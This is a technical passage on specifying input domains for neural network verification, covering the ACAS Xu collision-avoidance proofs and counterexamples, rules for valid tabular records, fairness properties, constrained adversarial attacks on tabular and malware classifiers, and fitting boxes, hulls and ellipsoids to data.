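The property's description covers only distance and speed, but the property applies only to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn. This part of the precondition, which the description omits, explains the counterexamples. Someone reading the description alone would expect "clear of conflict" to score well. Narrowing the precondition to encounters without a previous turn would remove all 36 networks and leave a different property about the other nine. If repeating a turn is acceptable, it makes more sense to change the postcondition. Property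 8's postcondition, for example, allows a network whose previous advisory was a weak left to advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left.

The explanation also seems incomplete. "Clear of conflict" has the highest score, which is the worst, only when all four turns score better. A preference for repeating the previous advisory explains why one turn would score better, but not why the other three would.

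Calling the behaviour acceptable doesn't make the counterexamples invalid either. Someone would have to show that the inputs can't occur, for example because no flight leads to a turn advisory when a slow intruder is 56,000 feet away. This would require analysing whole encounters rather than single inputs.

Property 8 also failed, and in this case Katz and colleagues concluded that the network was wrong and planned to retrain it. Its output disagreed with the original lookup table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

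### Collisions despite correct proofs

The properties above concern a single output. Bak and Tran instead checked whether the aircraft stay apart as the networks repeatedly issue advisories and the ownship follows them, a setup engineers call a closed loop. They assumed conditions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the networks' range.

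They added a step that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks run, then worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collision states into about 1.27 million cells and, for each cell, computed which states could have led to it one second earlier. They repeated this until they reached a valid starting state or ran out of predecessors. Whenever they reached a valid starting state, they replayed the encounter on the original system, without the rounding.

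Over the full operating ranges, this usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. They describe four collisions in detail.

| What happens | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final separation (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 309 |
| The ownship has cleared the intruder's path, and the system turns it back | 114 | 1,100 | 254 |
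| The ownship is fast and the aircraft start at different altitudes | 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 |
| The bearing passes from −π to π shortly before the collision | 111 | 390 | 471 |

In the first case, the aircraft start 62,001 feet apart, just outside the distance limit. The system advises a weak right turn at the first update within range, but the aircraft collide 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest either adding a "do not turn" advisory or extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks. In the second case, the system causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

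Most early failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed. They proved that the system with rounding is safe for speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. It was unsafe for speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and by refining the grid they found the collision at 964.1 ft/s in the original system.

Both results need some qualification. The proof covers the system with rounding, and Bak and Tran point out that the original system, without rounding, could still be unsafe. They also check the separation only once per second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks.

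In the collision at 964.1 ft/s, the aircraft came only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. This result may depend on a discrepancy between the two papers. Katz and colleagues give 40 seconds as the sixth value of τ, whereas Bak and Tran give 50, and in their record of this flight the networks switch at the times that 50 would imply. With 40, a different network would have run in ten of the 76 steps, and a different advisory in even one of those steps might have kept the aircraft more than 500 feet apart. The discrepancy doesn't affect the other three collisions because τ is 0 throughout.

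### Why the boxes did not prevent the collisions

The collisions don't contradict the earlier proofs, because none of the inputs in these four flights was in the boxes for properties 1 to 4. Those boxes only include ownship speeds of at least 980 ft/s, and the ownship flies slower than that in all four flights.

Larger boxes alone would not have solved the problem, because the postconditions are too weak. Property 3 requires that some turn rank above "clear of conflict" but does not specify which one. The turns that the system advises cause the second collision. Whether an advisory is safe depends on where both aircraft go next and on what the system advises a second later, possibly using a different network.

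A closed-loop property instead needs a precondition that specifies the states in which an encounter can begin. The aircraft's motion and the system's own advisories then determine which inputs the networks receive. To use single-output proofs in a safety argument, an engineer therefore has to show that the boxes contain every input that can arise in an encounter and that the required outputs together keep the aircraft apart.

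Random simulation would have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, with starting states spread evenly over the operating ranges. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches averaged about 17 collisions, and none of the 150 million encounters ended in a collision with the ownship flying faster than 452 ft/s. The backward search found one at 881.6 ft/s. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches averaged 0.07 collisions. These rates don't estimate the risk in real airspace, where encounters are not spread evenly over the ranges.

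### When an angle wraps around in flight

The fourth collision again involves the jump between −π and π. Seventeen seconds before the end, the intruder's bearing changes from −179.3° to 179.4°. The physical change is 1.3°, but the network's input moves across almost its entire range. At that moment, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause.

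Christensen and colleagues suspect the same problem in simplified collision-avoidance networks. Their horizontal networks, which take two angles as inputs, made errors on a much larger share of inputs than their vertical networks, which take no angles. But the vertical networks also had about 75 times as many training points each, so the angles may not be the only reason.

Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly as the direction passes π, but they leave testing this to future work. The valid pairs (sin ψ, cos ψ) would then lie on a circle, and a box around the whole circle includes points such as (0, 0) that no heading can produce. A verifier could return one of these points as an invalid counterexample. The engineer could keep the box in terms of ψ by treating the sine and cosine as part of the network, but then the verifier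 would have to handle those functions.

### Making the domain finite

If a network has only a few inputs, an engineer can avoid reasoning about infinitely many points by rounding the inputs to a grid. Jia and Rinard put a rounding step q in front of a network f, so that the deployed system computes f(q(x)). For a precondition P, it is then enough to run the network on the finite set

{q(x) : P(x)}

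and check the postcondition at each point.

They trained their own networks for this because they did not have access to the original training data. Their grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings and four values for each of the two speeds, for a total of 860,672 points. One processor core evaluated the larger of their two networks on all of them in 0.87 seconds. A conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check property 9 alone on that network. Enumeration needs no special verifier and works for any architecture. Running it on the deployed software also avoids errors caused by differences in floating-point arithmetic.

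Rounding to the grid changes which inputs a box contains. Property 4 requires a heading of exactly 0, so its box has no volume. The grid's headings are 9° apart, so after rounding, 0 represents all headings within 4.5° of it, and real encounters can satisfy the precondition.

But inputs near the edge of a box can round to grid points outside it. Property 9 has bearings from −0.4 to −0.14, and Jia and Rinard count 60 grid points inside its box, but a bearing of −0.4 rounds to −0.47, which is outside. They define the set to check as every grid point that an input in the box can round to, so the count should be 90. Checking the whole grid avoids this problem, provided the engineer also tests the postcondition at the extra points. The whole grid also includes both −π and π, so no heading is left out.

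The grid check by Christensen and colleagues applies the same idea to agreement with a complete lookup table instead of a few selected properties. Their open-source horizontal system has 40 networks, each with 53,792 grid points. The networks match the table's advisory at 99.65% of the points on average, so the table of exceptions is small and the combined system takes up less than 5 megabytes.

In operation, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point, so every advisory it returns has been checked. The advisory may still not suit the actual encounter, because rounding can change the distance by up to 4,000 feet (the two largest distances on the grid are 48,000 and 56,000 feet) and each angle by up to 4.5°. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest grid point gave effective advisories. These simulations support the approach but do not prove that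 it is safe for every encounter.

The guarantee also assumes that the table is right. Networks that match it everywhere will reproduce any bad advice it contains.

Christensen and colleagues' most restrictive assumption is that both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s. The full ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s), and in all four of Bak and Tran's collisions the intruder was flying at 390 ft/s or more. The horizontal networks don't receive speed as an input, so they would give the same advice for an intruder at 1,100 ft/s as for one at 200 ft/s, and a separate check would have to reject the faster one.

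Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion points per network. Evaluating them at the speed Jia and Rinard report would take about 20 minutes, although a more demanding task would probably need larger networks and a much larger table of exceptions. Enumeration becomes impossible when a network has many inputs. Even if each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ images to check.

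## Tabular and structured inputs: encoding the rules that valid records obey

The five ACAS Xu inputs hardly constrain one another, so a box suits them. The fields of a loan application, a patient record or a network traffic log constrain one another much more. For example, an 18-year-old can't have worked for 50 years. Because each field in this kind of tabular data has a name and a meaning, someone who knows the subject can often write down the rules that valid records obey, which nobody can do for the pixels of a runway image.

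### A rule between two fields

Suppose that a lender's network computes

score = age − years employed − 10,

and that the score must be positive. Ages in the lender's records run from 18 to 75, and years employed from 0 to 50. Over this box, a verifier can return the counterexample (18, 50), with a score of −42. No such applicant exists. If nobody starts work before 16, then

years employed ≤ age − 16.

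Every record that obeys this rule scores at least 16 − 10 = 6, so the property holds once the engineer adds the rule to the precondition. The box contains 2,958 pairs of whole numbers. The rule removes 1,176 of them, including all 946 that violate the postcondition.

The rule isn't quite true, however. A 60-year-old who joined the family business at 14 has worked for 46 years, but the rule allows only 44. This applicant scores 4, so the network's output is correct, but the proof doesn't cover the application. The weaker rule "years employed ≤ age − 11" covers more people and is still enough for a proof, because the lowest possible score is s − 10, where s is the earliest starting age. It still excludes a 40-year-old actor who first worked at eight and scores −2. This is a real counterexample, and an engineer who doesn't look for exceptions to the rule will miss it.

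Networks usually receive rescaled fields, so the engineer has to rescale the rule too. If a′ and y′ are age and years employed, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the 16-year rule becomes 50y′ ≤ 57a′ + 2. An engineer who instead writes y′ ≤ a′ − 16 has a precondition that no record satisfies, so the resulting proof is vacuous.

### Which rules fit in a box

The table lists the main kinds of rule. In the constraints, a is age, y is years employed, and z is an input that equals 1 if the record belongs to a category and 0 if it doesn't.

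| Kind of rule | Example | Constraint | Fits in one box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Age is between 18 and 75 | 18 ≤ a ≤ 75 | Yes |
| Field that cannot change | Age stays at its recorded value a₀ | a = a₀ | Yes, with equal bounds |
| Whole number | Years employed | y is an integer | No |
| One-hot category | Exactly one job | Each z is 0 or 1, and they sum to 1 | No |
| Linear relation | Nobody starts work before 16 | y ≤ a − 16 | No |
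| Condition | Students are at most 35 | a ≤ 75 − 40 · z_student | No |
| Ratio | r is debt d divided by income m | r · m = d, which is not linear | No |
| Rule of an underlying object | An edited program still runs | Often no formula in terms of the fields | No |

An engineer who uses a box-only verifier has to drop the rules in the last six rows. Dropping them never makes a proof wrong, but the proof may fail on records that can't exist, as it did at (18, 50). Adding a false rule makes the proof easier, but the proof no longer covers some real records.

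Some tools accept more than boxes. Marabou, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), takes arbitrary linear properties. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe the latest version of a verification toolbox that represents inputs as star sets. A star set contains all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Pα ≤ q,

where c is a centre, the v's are directions and the inequalities Pα ≤ q limit how far x may move along them. For the lending example, c can be the origin and the directions can be the two axes, so that α₁ is the age and α₂ the years employed. Four of the inequalities then give the ranges and a fifth gives the 16-year rule.

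Linear inequalities cannot force a field to be a whole number, which requires a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to represent a network as such a program, with one variable per input, linear constraints that confine the inputs to the chosen region, and further constraints for each layer's calculations. A linear rule about records adds another constraint on the inputs, and a condition such as the one for students needs only a variable that is 0 or 1.

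A box-only verifier can sometimes prove the same property if the engineer splits the domain into smaller boxes. For ages 18 to 23, the 16-year rule limits employment to at most 7 years, so the lowest score in that box is 18 − 7 − 10 = 1. Checking ten such boxes, each covering up to six ages, proves the property for every record that obeys the rule. The boxes leave no gaps because recorded ages are whole numbers.

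Ratios are harder because they multiply two variables. If the lender's software calculates r from d and m, the engineer can treat that calculation as part of the network, as with the sine and cosine of an angle. The verifier then has to handle a division.

### One-hot categories

A network's inputs must be numbers, so engineers usually give a field such as "job" one input per category. In this one-hot encoding, the input for the record's category is 1 and the others are 0. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, list the two conditions for a valid encoding: every input is 0 or 1, and exactly one is 1.

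A box enforces neither condition. Five fields with ten categories each need 50 inputs, and a box that lets each input range from 0 to 1 has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Only 10⁵ of these corners are valid combinations, about one in 11 billion. In almost all the others, the job field has several categories selected or none. The box also contains all the points between the corners, which are invalid because they have fractional values.

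The linear constraint that the ten inputs of each field sum to 1 removes every invalid corner. It still allows mixtures such as half "student" and half "retired", on which a network can behave differently than on valid records. For example, in a field with two categories, a network that computes |z₁ − z₂| − 0.5 outputs 0.5 for both valid encodings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but −0.5 for the mixture (0.5, 0.5). A verifier that enforces the sum rule but doesn't require whole-number inputs will therefore report an invalid counterexample to "the output is positive".

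The engineer can declare the inputs as integers in a mixed-integer program, or verify each combination of categories separately. In the second approach, the input domain of each query is a box, because only the numerical fields vary. At one second per combination, the 10⁵ combinations above would take about 28 hours.

Some networks also receive their numerical fields as bits. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) tested such networks on Adult, a public census dataset used to predict whether someone's income is above a set amount. The researchers allowed up to ε bits to flip in each numerical field, kept the categories fixed, and searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which the robustness property held. They then checked whether any valid input could produce that confidence. For ε = 4 and ε = 5, none could, so the guarantee appears vacuous at those settings.

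### Pairs of records that differ in a protected field

Fairness properties compare two records, so their precondition describes pairs. *FairQuant* (2024) calls a classifier individually fair over a domain X if changing only a protected field, such as sex or race, never changes the result. If j is the protected field, the precondition is

{(x, x′) : x and x′ in X, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j},

and the postcondition is f(x) = f(x′). A verifier can check this by running two copies of the network that share all the other fields. There is also a local version, which fixes x to one person's record. If the protected field has only two values, the local version doesn't need a verifier, because running the network twice gives the answer.

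Verifying the property over a whole domain is much harder. In 2020, Urban and colleagues released Libra, which used abstract interpretation, a method that tracks sets of possible values through the network. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) instead combined a logic-based constraint solver with network pruning, which makes the problem smaller, and was evaluated on 25 real-world networks. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) built the guarantee into training, on the grounds that verification alone doesn't make an unfair network fairer.

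Current tools also certify fairness around individual records. Tumlin and colleagues tested two small networks on the Adult records. When only the sensitive field could change, they certified 89% of records for one network and 87% for the other. When the remaining fields could also move by up to ε, the share fell steadily:

| Network | Sensitive field only | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
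| Two hidden layers, 16 and 8 units | 89% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| One hidden layer, 50 units | 87% | 86% | 71% | 27% |

A record without a certificate may still be treated fairly, since the verifier may have failed to find a proof. If each field can vary independently within the neighbourhoods, they also contain combinations of values that no person could have, and some of the decline may come from those.

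Holding the other fields fixed can also produce unrealistic records. The Adult records include a family relationship field, whose values include "husband" and "wife". If the verifier changes only the sex in a husband's record, the result is a female husband, a combination that practically never occurs in the data. Such a counterexample shows that the network uses the sex field, but not that any real woman would receive a different decision.

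Such a precondition can also miss real discrimination. Suppose a network ignores the sex field but lowers the score of anyone recorded as "wife". Changing only the sex field never changes the output, so the property holds for every record even though the network penalises married women. To detect this, the engineer can change "husband" to "wife" along with the sex field. It is less clear whether to change fields such as working hours and occupation, which can differ between men and women on average but need not change for a particular person. Deciding which fields to change requires a view about how sex affects people's lives, which the engineer should state alongside the guarantee.

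### Attacks that obey the rules

Security researchers must also decide which records are valid when they search for altered records that a network misclassifies. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) distinguishes limits on which fields an attacker can change, limits on each field's range, and relations between fields. A failed attack does not prove that the network is correct, but attack studies measure how much the rules affect attack success.

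In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) extracted rules from two datasets, one of network connections and one of phishing and legitimate web pages. They attacked their neural networks with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly shifts the inputs in the direction that increases the network's error. Up to 82% of the altered records broke the rules. The researchers then used a constraint solver to change those records until they complied. In the phishing experiment, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy, and the researchers concluded that rules make a network harder to attack. They counted a record as correctly classified if the solver couldn't repair it, because they assumed a deployed system would reject it.

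Ben-Tov and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same kind of rules on the phishing data. Their attack respects the type of each field and changes as few fields as possible before the repair step. It produced records that obeyed the rules and fooled the network in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60% in the earlier work. Much of the protection that Sheatsley and colleagues measured therefore seems to have come from weak attacks.

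*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares more than 200 models on five datasets, using an attack that takes the rules into account. The table gives its results for one type of network, TabTransformer, trained without synthetic data. In adversarial training, the network also learns from attacked records.

| Dataset | Fields | Rules | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
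|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Credit scoring | 28 | 9 | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 93.6% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Intensive-care survival | 186 | 31 | 75.5% | 45.9% | 65.1% |

Having many rules doesn't guarantee robustness. The botnet data has 360 linear rules, but an attack reduced the accuracy of another type of network, TabNet, from 96.0% to 0.0%. Every rule in the malware data involves most of the 24,222 fields, which makes valid alterations hard to find. An accuracy of 94% on this data may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the search rather than robustness.

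Simonetto and colleagues also found that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness. Removing the rules gives an attacker more records to choose from, but the attack then probably searches among records that the system would reject and misses valid ones that would succeed. A proof over the larger set doesn't have this problem, because it covers the valid records too.

An altered record can obey the written rules and still be impossible. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to edit the addresses and code of 11 real phishing pages to match altered records. Their best attack variant produced working pages that evaded detection in about 55% of cases. Adding rules extracted from the data did no better than changing as few fields as possible. The extracted rules covered coarse facts, such as an address having no more digits than characters, but missed subtler relations between the proportions of different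 kinds of link.

### Packets and executable files

The fields in a security dataset describe an object, such as a network connection or a program, that has rules of its own. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) gives the example of packets that don't obey TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet. Some of these rules carry over to the fields. SSH, a remote login service, runs over the protocol TCP, so a record in the SSH category must also be in the TCP category:

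z_SSH ≤ z_TCP.

Similarly, only TCP connections have TCP flags. If k is the number of flags and K is its largest possible value, the constraint is k ≤ K · z_TCP. Both constraints are linear, but each z must still be 0 or 1.

Executable files are harder. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified malware detectors that receive 2,381 fields per file. Of these, 2,091 contain hashes, which are numbers that a fixed function computes from other data. A small shift in a hash usually corresponds to no edit that anyone could make to the file. The researchers note that a verifier can likewise change a binary field such as "has a debug section" by 0.1, which has no meaning for the program. The fields also have very different ranges. After rescaling, the binary ones lie between −2.1 and 0.5, whereas some hashes reach 361, so the same ε would be a large change to one field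 and a negligible change to another. The researchers therefore chose perturbations by field type and range. They wrote 1,200 separate boxes, one for each combination of 100 files, four choices of field type and three sizes of change.

*Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* (Johnson, 2024) also reports tests of detectors that receive a program as a greyscale image, with bytes converted to pixels. For the largest network, one verifier certified 88% of 125 images when each pixel could change by 1/255, and 67% when it could change by 3/255. Johnson notes that the altered images may not correspond to valid programs. The permitted ranges are also too narrow, because an attacker who adds or moves bytes can change individual pixels by far more than 3/255.

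A better precondition starts from the edits that an attacker can make. Tumlin and colleagues describe a newer malware benchmark based on edits that keep the program working, such as appending harmless bytes. For some fields, this gives exact linear rules. Suppose that a detector receives the file's size n and the number of times c_b that each byte value b occurs. After bytes have been appended, the new values n′ and c′_b satisfy

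c′_b ≥ c_b for every b, and n′ − n = Σ_b (c′_b − c_b).

Fields that describe only the program's code stay fixed. But if the detector also receives the file's entropy, a measure of how evenly the byte values are distributed, that field changes too, and its formula contains logarithms. Holding the entropy fixed while the counts vary produces impossible records, like the female husband. Letting the entropy vary over a range wide enough to cover every real edit keeps those edits in the domain, but also admits some impossible records.

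### Rules from experts and rules from data

Experts can explain why a rule should hold, but they miss rules and sometimes state false ones. A systematic review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), found 28 studies that handled relations between fields and 14 that used handwritten rules. It warns that incomplete or badly specified rules can let through invalid records or exclude too many possibilities.

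Ben-Tov and colleagues list four rules that earlier researchers wrote for records of 45,000 bank clients. One requires students to be single and at most 35 years old. It holds for 99.8% of the records, so about 90 real clients break it. That percentage overstates how well the rule fits students, because everyone who isn't a student satisfies it automatically. If 2% of the clients are students, one student in ten breaks it. Another rule requires administrative staff to have secondary education as their highest level. It holds for 100.0% of the records, but an administrator could have a degree.

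Algorithms can extract rules from data instead. Sheatsley and colleagues used one that starts with every possible rule of a certain form, goes through the records one by one, and deletes each rule that a record breaks. They illustrate it with four kinds of network connection: SSH over TCP, DNS (which looks up internet addresses) over TCP, DNS over another protocol called UDP, and NTP (which synchronises clocks) over UDP. The algorithm correctly learns that SSH requires TCP and NTP requires UDP. If the sample contained no DNS connections over UDP, the algorithm would also keep the rule that DNS requires TCP, which would exclude most ordinary DNS lookups.

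This algorithm deletes a rule after a single exception, so one corrupted record can remove a correct rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a method that tolerates exceptions in up to 1% of cases and produces denial constraints, which list conditions that can't all hold at once. They measured how many real, held-out bank records each rule set admitted. They also changed fields in those records to break one of the expert rules, and measured how often the extracted rules rejected the altered records.

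| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Real records admitted | Deliberately broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion after one exception | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

When an engineer uses a rule set as a precondition, the share of real records it admits estimates its coverage. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose 5,000 rules because that set gives the best balance between the two percentages. That balance suits an attack study, but in a proof, invalid counterexamples reveal a missing rule, whereas a false rule removes real people from the guarantee without any sign in the verifier's output. With the 5,000 rules, a proof would omit nearly 12% of clients, even though each rule had few exceptions in the training data. For verification, it makes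 more sense to start with a small set that admits almost everyone and add a rule only when a counterexample shows that it is needed.

### Testing an extracted rule

The simplest test is to extract the rules from one part of the data and count how many of the remaining records break them. When Sheatsley and colleagues did this, 401 of 22,544 unseen network connections broke at least one rule, as did 14 of the unseen web pages (0.45%). Many rules can be false even when few records break them. The training connections alone gave 5,874 rules, but the full dataset gave 5,330. If both runs started from the same list of possible rules, 544 of the rules from the training connections (about 9%) were accidents of that sample. For the web pages, the count fell from 2,143 to 1,995.

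To test a single rule, the engineer should count only the unseen records to which it applies. For a rule about students, that means only the students, however many other clients there are. If none of n independent students breaks the rule, the true share of exceptions is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 students. As with the runway images, holding back a whole branch, network or year is better than splitting the records at random.

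The engineer then has to check each exception. The rule can stay if the exception is a typing error, such as a student recorded as 350 years old, but it has to be weakened or dropped if the exception is a real client, such as a married student of 40.

A rule that every record in a dataset obeys may still not be a requirement for valid records. Sheatsley and colleagues found that their algorithm had learned some facts about the protocols, such as that a rejected connection transfers no data. It had also learned that connections to a particular service that failed during setup were spread across many destinations. The researchers traced this pattern almost entirely to attackers scanning the network. The protocol doesn't require this pattern, and a misconfigured computer that keeps trying to reach the same server could break it. An expert can spot such a rule by trying to describe a valid record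 that it would exclude.

Language models may help propose rules. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) tested two recent models on datasets with known equations, inequalities and logical dependencies. The models received 70% of each dataset, and the researchers tested the proposed rules on hidden rows, half valid and half invalid. Models that could use tools to check and revise their proposals detected more invalid rows than models answering a single prompt, and raised proportionally fewer false alarms. For a precondition, false alarms matter more than missed invalid rows, because each false alarm is a valid record that the proof would leave out.

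## Fitting boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids to data

If nobody can write down the rules for valid inputs, an engineer can draw a shape around recorded inputs and use it as the precondition. The choice of shape can determine whether the property holds. In the two-sensor example, if the recorded readings fill the strip |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1, the smallest box around them is the whole unit square, where the property fails. Their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, is the strip itself, where the property holds. The smallest ellipse around them lets the readings differ by up to 0.14 and extends past the end of the scale to about 1.14, but f stays above 0.35 inside it.

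A fitted shape can exclude valid inputs or include meaningless ones. For several shapes, a short argument gives an upper bound on the share of new valid inputs that will fall outside. No similar argument works for the meaningless inputs inside, because the data contain no examples of them.

### Computing the shapes

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the recorded inputs, each a list of d numbers. The min–max box bounds each variable by its smallest and largest recorded values. Computing it requires one pass through the data and gives 2d numbers.

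The convex hull consists of all weighted averages of the recorded inputs:

{λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ : every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1}.

A linear program can test whether a new input x is in the hull by searching for nonnegative weights, summing to one, that give x as a weighted average of the data points. Listing the hull's facets (flat faces) is much harder. Each facet adds one inequality, and the number of facets for n points in d dimensions can grow like n^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. For 10,000 points, that is on the order of 10⁸ facets in five dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten.

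An ellipsoid with centre c is the set of points x with (x − c)ᵀM(x − c) ≤ 1, where the matrix M sets its size and orientation. Standard convex optimisation software can find the minimum-volume ellipsoid that contains all the data. In d dimensions, at most d(d + 3)/2 of the data points determine this ellipsoid, the same as the number of free values in c and M.

The Mahalanobis ellipsoid is easier to compute. It uses the data's mean m and their covariance matrix S, which records how the variables vary together, and contains every point whose Mahalanobis distance

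D(x) = √((x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m))

is at most a chosen radius r. This distance measures how unusual a point is, given the directions in which the data vary. Suppose that the two sensors' true value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and that each sensor's error is equally likely to lie anywhere within ±0.05. The impossible pair (1, 0) and the ordinary pair (0.9, 0.9) are at similar ordinary distances from the mean, 0.71 and 0.57. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 24 and 1.4.

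An engineer can also use many small regions, such as a ball around each recorded input or a box around each cluster of inputs. The usual clustering method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

### Giving the shapes to a verifier

Every verifier accepts a box. For other shapes, an engineer can often put extra layers in front of the network and let the verifier search a box of inputs to those layers. Boetius and Leue use such layers in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) to generate pairs of inputs for properties such as fairness. They construct the layers by hand instead of training them, so that they produce exactly the intended set.

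A rotated box needs one linear layer, x = Ry, where R is the rotation and y ranges over an ordinary box. A zonotope, which is a star set constrained only by −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 for each i, also needs only one linear layer. Its sides can be slanted, so it can fit correlated data more closely than a box.

For a hull, the verifier can search over the weights λᵢ instead of listing the facets. If it accepts only boxes, extra layers can generate the weights from inputs in a box. For a triangle, two numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 cut the interval [0, 1] into three pieces of lengths min(u₁, u₂), |u₁ − u₂| and 1 − max(u₁, u₂). These lengths are never negative and always sum to 1, so they can serve as the weights, and ReLU units can compute them. The drawback is the number of weights, since a hull around 60,000 digit images would replace 784 inputs with 60,000 weights.

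Linear inequalities can't describe an ellipsoid's curved surface exactly, so a verifier limited to them needs a polytope that encloses the ellipsoid, such as a rotated box aligned with the ellipsoid's axes. A proof over the polytope also covers the ellipsoid, but the polytope may be much larger.

Verifying a union of regions takes one query per region. The queries can run in parallel, but the guarantee covers only the regions where the proof succeeds. Training sets can contain hundreds of millions of items, and Cordeiro and colleagues consider it infeasible to write a dataset that large directly into a specification.

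### How many new inputs fall outside

If the n recorded inputs and the next input in operation are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, then all n + 1 inputs are interchangeable, so their values give no information about which came last.

Fit the shape to all n + 1 inputs, then remove one and fit it again. If the removed input lies outside the new shape, it must be one of the points that determined the old one. If at most k points determine the shape, this can happen for at most k of the n + 1 inputs. The new input is equally likely to be any of them, so

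P(new input falls outside) ≤ k/(n + 1).

For the box, k is at most 2d, because only the smallest and largest values of each variable matter. For the minimum-volume ellipsoid, k is at most d(d + 3)/2. An input falls outside the convex hull of the others exactly when it is a vertex of the full hull, so the probability that a new input falls outside the hull equals the expected number of vertices of the hull of n + 1 points, divided by n + 1.

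| Shape | Probability that a new input falls outside | d = 5, n = 10,000 | d = 784, n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max box | At most 2d/(n + 1) | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Minimum-volume ellipsoid | At most d(d + 3)/2 divided by n + 1 | 0.2% | No useful limit (the formula gives 514%) |
| Convex hull | Expected number of vertices of n + 1 points, divided by n + 1 | Depends on the distribution | Depends on the distribution |

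The last column uses the dimensions of MNIST. Pixel values are discrete, but the limit for the box still holds because a new value that equals the old maximum is inside the box. For the hull, an engineer can estimate the probability that a new input falls outside by testing each recorded input against the hull of the others. The share that falls outside is an unbiased estimate of this probability for a hull fitted to n − 1 points.

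These probabilities are averages over all the samples an engineer might have collected, so the probability for a particular sample can be higher. But the share of new inputs that fall outside exceeds ten times its average in at most 10% of samples. With five input variables and 10,000 records, at least 90% of samples therefore give a box that misses no more than 1% of new inputs.

The argument gives no useful limit for a Mahalanobis ellipsoid fitted to all the data, because every point affects the mean and the covariance. The engineer can solve this problem by splitting the data, computing m and S from one part and setting r to the largest distance among the q inputs in the other. A new input falls outside only if its distance is the largest of the q + 1, which has probability 1/(q + 1) in any number of dimensions. With q = 5,000, that is 0.02%. However, r may have to be so large that the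 ellipsoid also contains many meaningless inputs.

### Why hulls miss new points in high dimensions

A convex hull can work well when there are few inputs and many records. *Intrinsic volumes of inscribed random polytopes in smooth convex bodies* (2009) notes that, for points spread uniformly over a convex body of fixed dimension, the hull's expected volume approaches the body's as the number of points grows. In high dimensions, however, an enormous number of points is needed for the two volumes to be close.

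A new point lies outside the hull if, in some direction, it is more extreme than every recorded point. One variable has only two directions, up and down, but hundreds of variables have so many that almost every new point is the most extreme in at least one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) attributes this to volume concentrating near the boundary of high-dimensional shapes. The outer tenth of a ball's radius contains 65% of its volume in ten dimensions and 99.997% in a hundred, so nearly all random points in a high-dimensional ball lie close to its surface.

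The problem is most obvious when there are no more records than dimensions. Three points in three-dimensional space form a triangle, and a random fourth point almost never lies in its plane. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless when there are more dimensions than records.

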